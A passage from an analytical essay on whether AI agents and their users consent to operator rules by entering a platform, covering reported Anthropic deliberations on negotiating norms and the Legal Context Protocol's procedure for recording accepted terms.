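An agent under an operator's rules is in the same position as one outvoted by a majority. The operator can take no more than the agent would lose by leaving, which is 6 with a rival platform and 10 without one, and an agent that stays is acquiescing, even in the first row. Entry can count as consent to the rules in force at the time, and perhaps to a known procedure for changing them, but not to whatever the operator later decides.

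An agent that has never been on the platform loses nothing by staying out if the platform created an opportunity that did not exist before, so its entry passes the baseline test even if there is no other platform. The terms may still be harsh, as they were for the agent that needed a relay in the bargaining example. As in that example, the answer changes if the platform made agents depend on it, for instance by buying its rivals. It also changes for the houses on the power line if the operator attaches new rules to a connection they already have. This reasoning about entry does not apply to Ye and Steinhardt's agents, because the researchers placed them in an environment they could not leave.

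Singh is also sceptical of consent by clicking. Websites and apps show users how their information will be used, and users accept because the terms are complex and non-negotiable. An agent could read every word of the terms, which would address their complexity, but it still could not negotiate them.

### Anthropic's negotiating norms

In October 2026, NDTV Profit relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was consulting legal experts about rules for agents that negotiate on people's behalf. The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company was reportedly still exploring questions, including how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome for the other side, and how often an agent should ask its user for guidance during a negotiation.

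The user's consent matters here because an agent that follows a norm of fairness may hold back for the other side's sake and win less for its user. If the agent asks first, the user can approve or refuse the concession. If Anthropic instead builds the norm into its models, users accept it by choosing Claude. This consent by entry is fairly convincing as long as users know about the norm and can choose another company's agent.

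The counterparty's consent matters less to the norm itself. A counterparty can turn down any deal it dislikes, but it does not choose how Anthropic's agents behave. Anthropic is also considering digitally signed documents that would let an agent prove what its user has instructed it to do and which rules it must follow. Such a document would help a counterparty decide whether to trust the agent, but would not require the counterparty to approve the rules. None of the reported ideas involves asking the agent itself to approve them.

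A norm that binds only one company's agents leaves them vulnerable to rivals that do not follow it. Agents from several companies would follow the same norm only if those companies agreed on it or a marketplace imposed it.

### A record of what the parties accepted

The Legal Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to find the legal terms of a deal before they make it and to prove afterwards what those terms were. It leaves the content of the terms to the parties. The American Arbitration Association, which helps businesses settle disputes outside the courts, launched the protocol in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger, and Google and IBM are among the founding contributors. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, existing systems can show what an agent paid and who acted, but not the legal terms of the deal.

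The minimum is very small. According to the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, in a version from before the launch, a service only has to put one file at a fixed place on its website, with a link to its terms. Everything else is optional. A service can add a digital fingerprint of the terms, which changes if anyone alters the document. It can also require a signature, in which case the Legal Context Protocol has the buyer's agent go through these steps:

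1. The agent downloads the terms and checks the fingerprint.
2. It compares the terms with a policy that its user has set.
3. If the policy requires it, the agent passes the decision to a person.
4. The agent or the person signs, and the system records who accepted which document and when.

This procedure seeks the user's consent, which the agent gives on the user's behalf. The user's policy determines what the agent has authority to sign, although the Legal Context Protocol warns the other party not to assume that a signature settles every question about that authority. The service has already accepted the terms by offering them. The procedure does not seek approval from the agent itself or from third parties whom the deal may affect, such as the friends in Alice's photograph.

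Without a signature, the Legal Context Protocol relies on a form of consent by entry. Under the protocol, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead with the purchase has given "affirmative consent", as a person does by using a website under its posted terms. This is reasonable when the buyer can choose among many sellers but, like any consent by entry, it is weaker when the buyer depends on a single supplier and can't easily refuse the terms.

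The American Arbitration Association says the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. A court or an arbitrator would still have to enforce it. The record, like any log of signatures, also cannot show whether the buyer consented or merely acquiesced.
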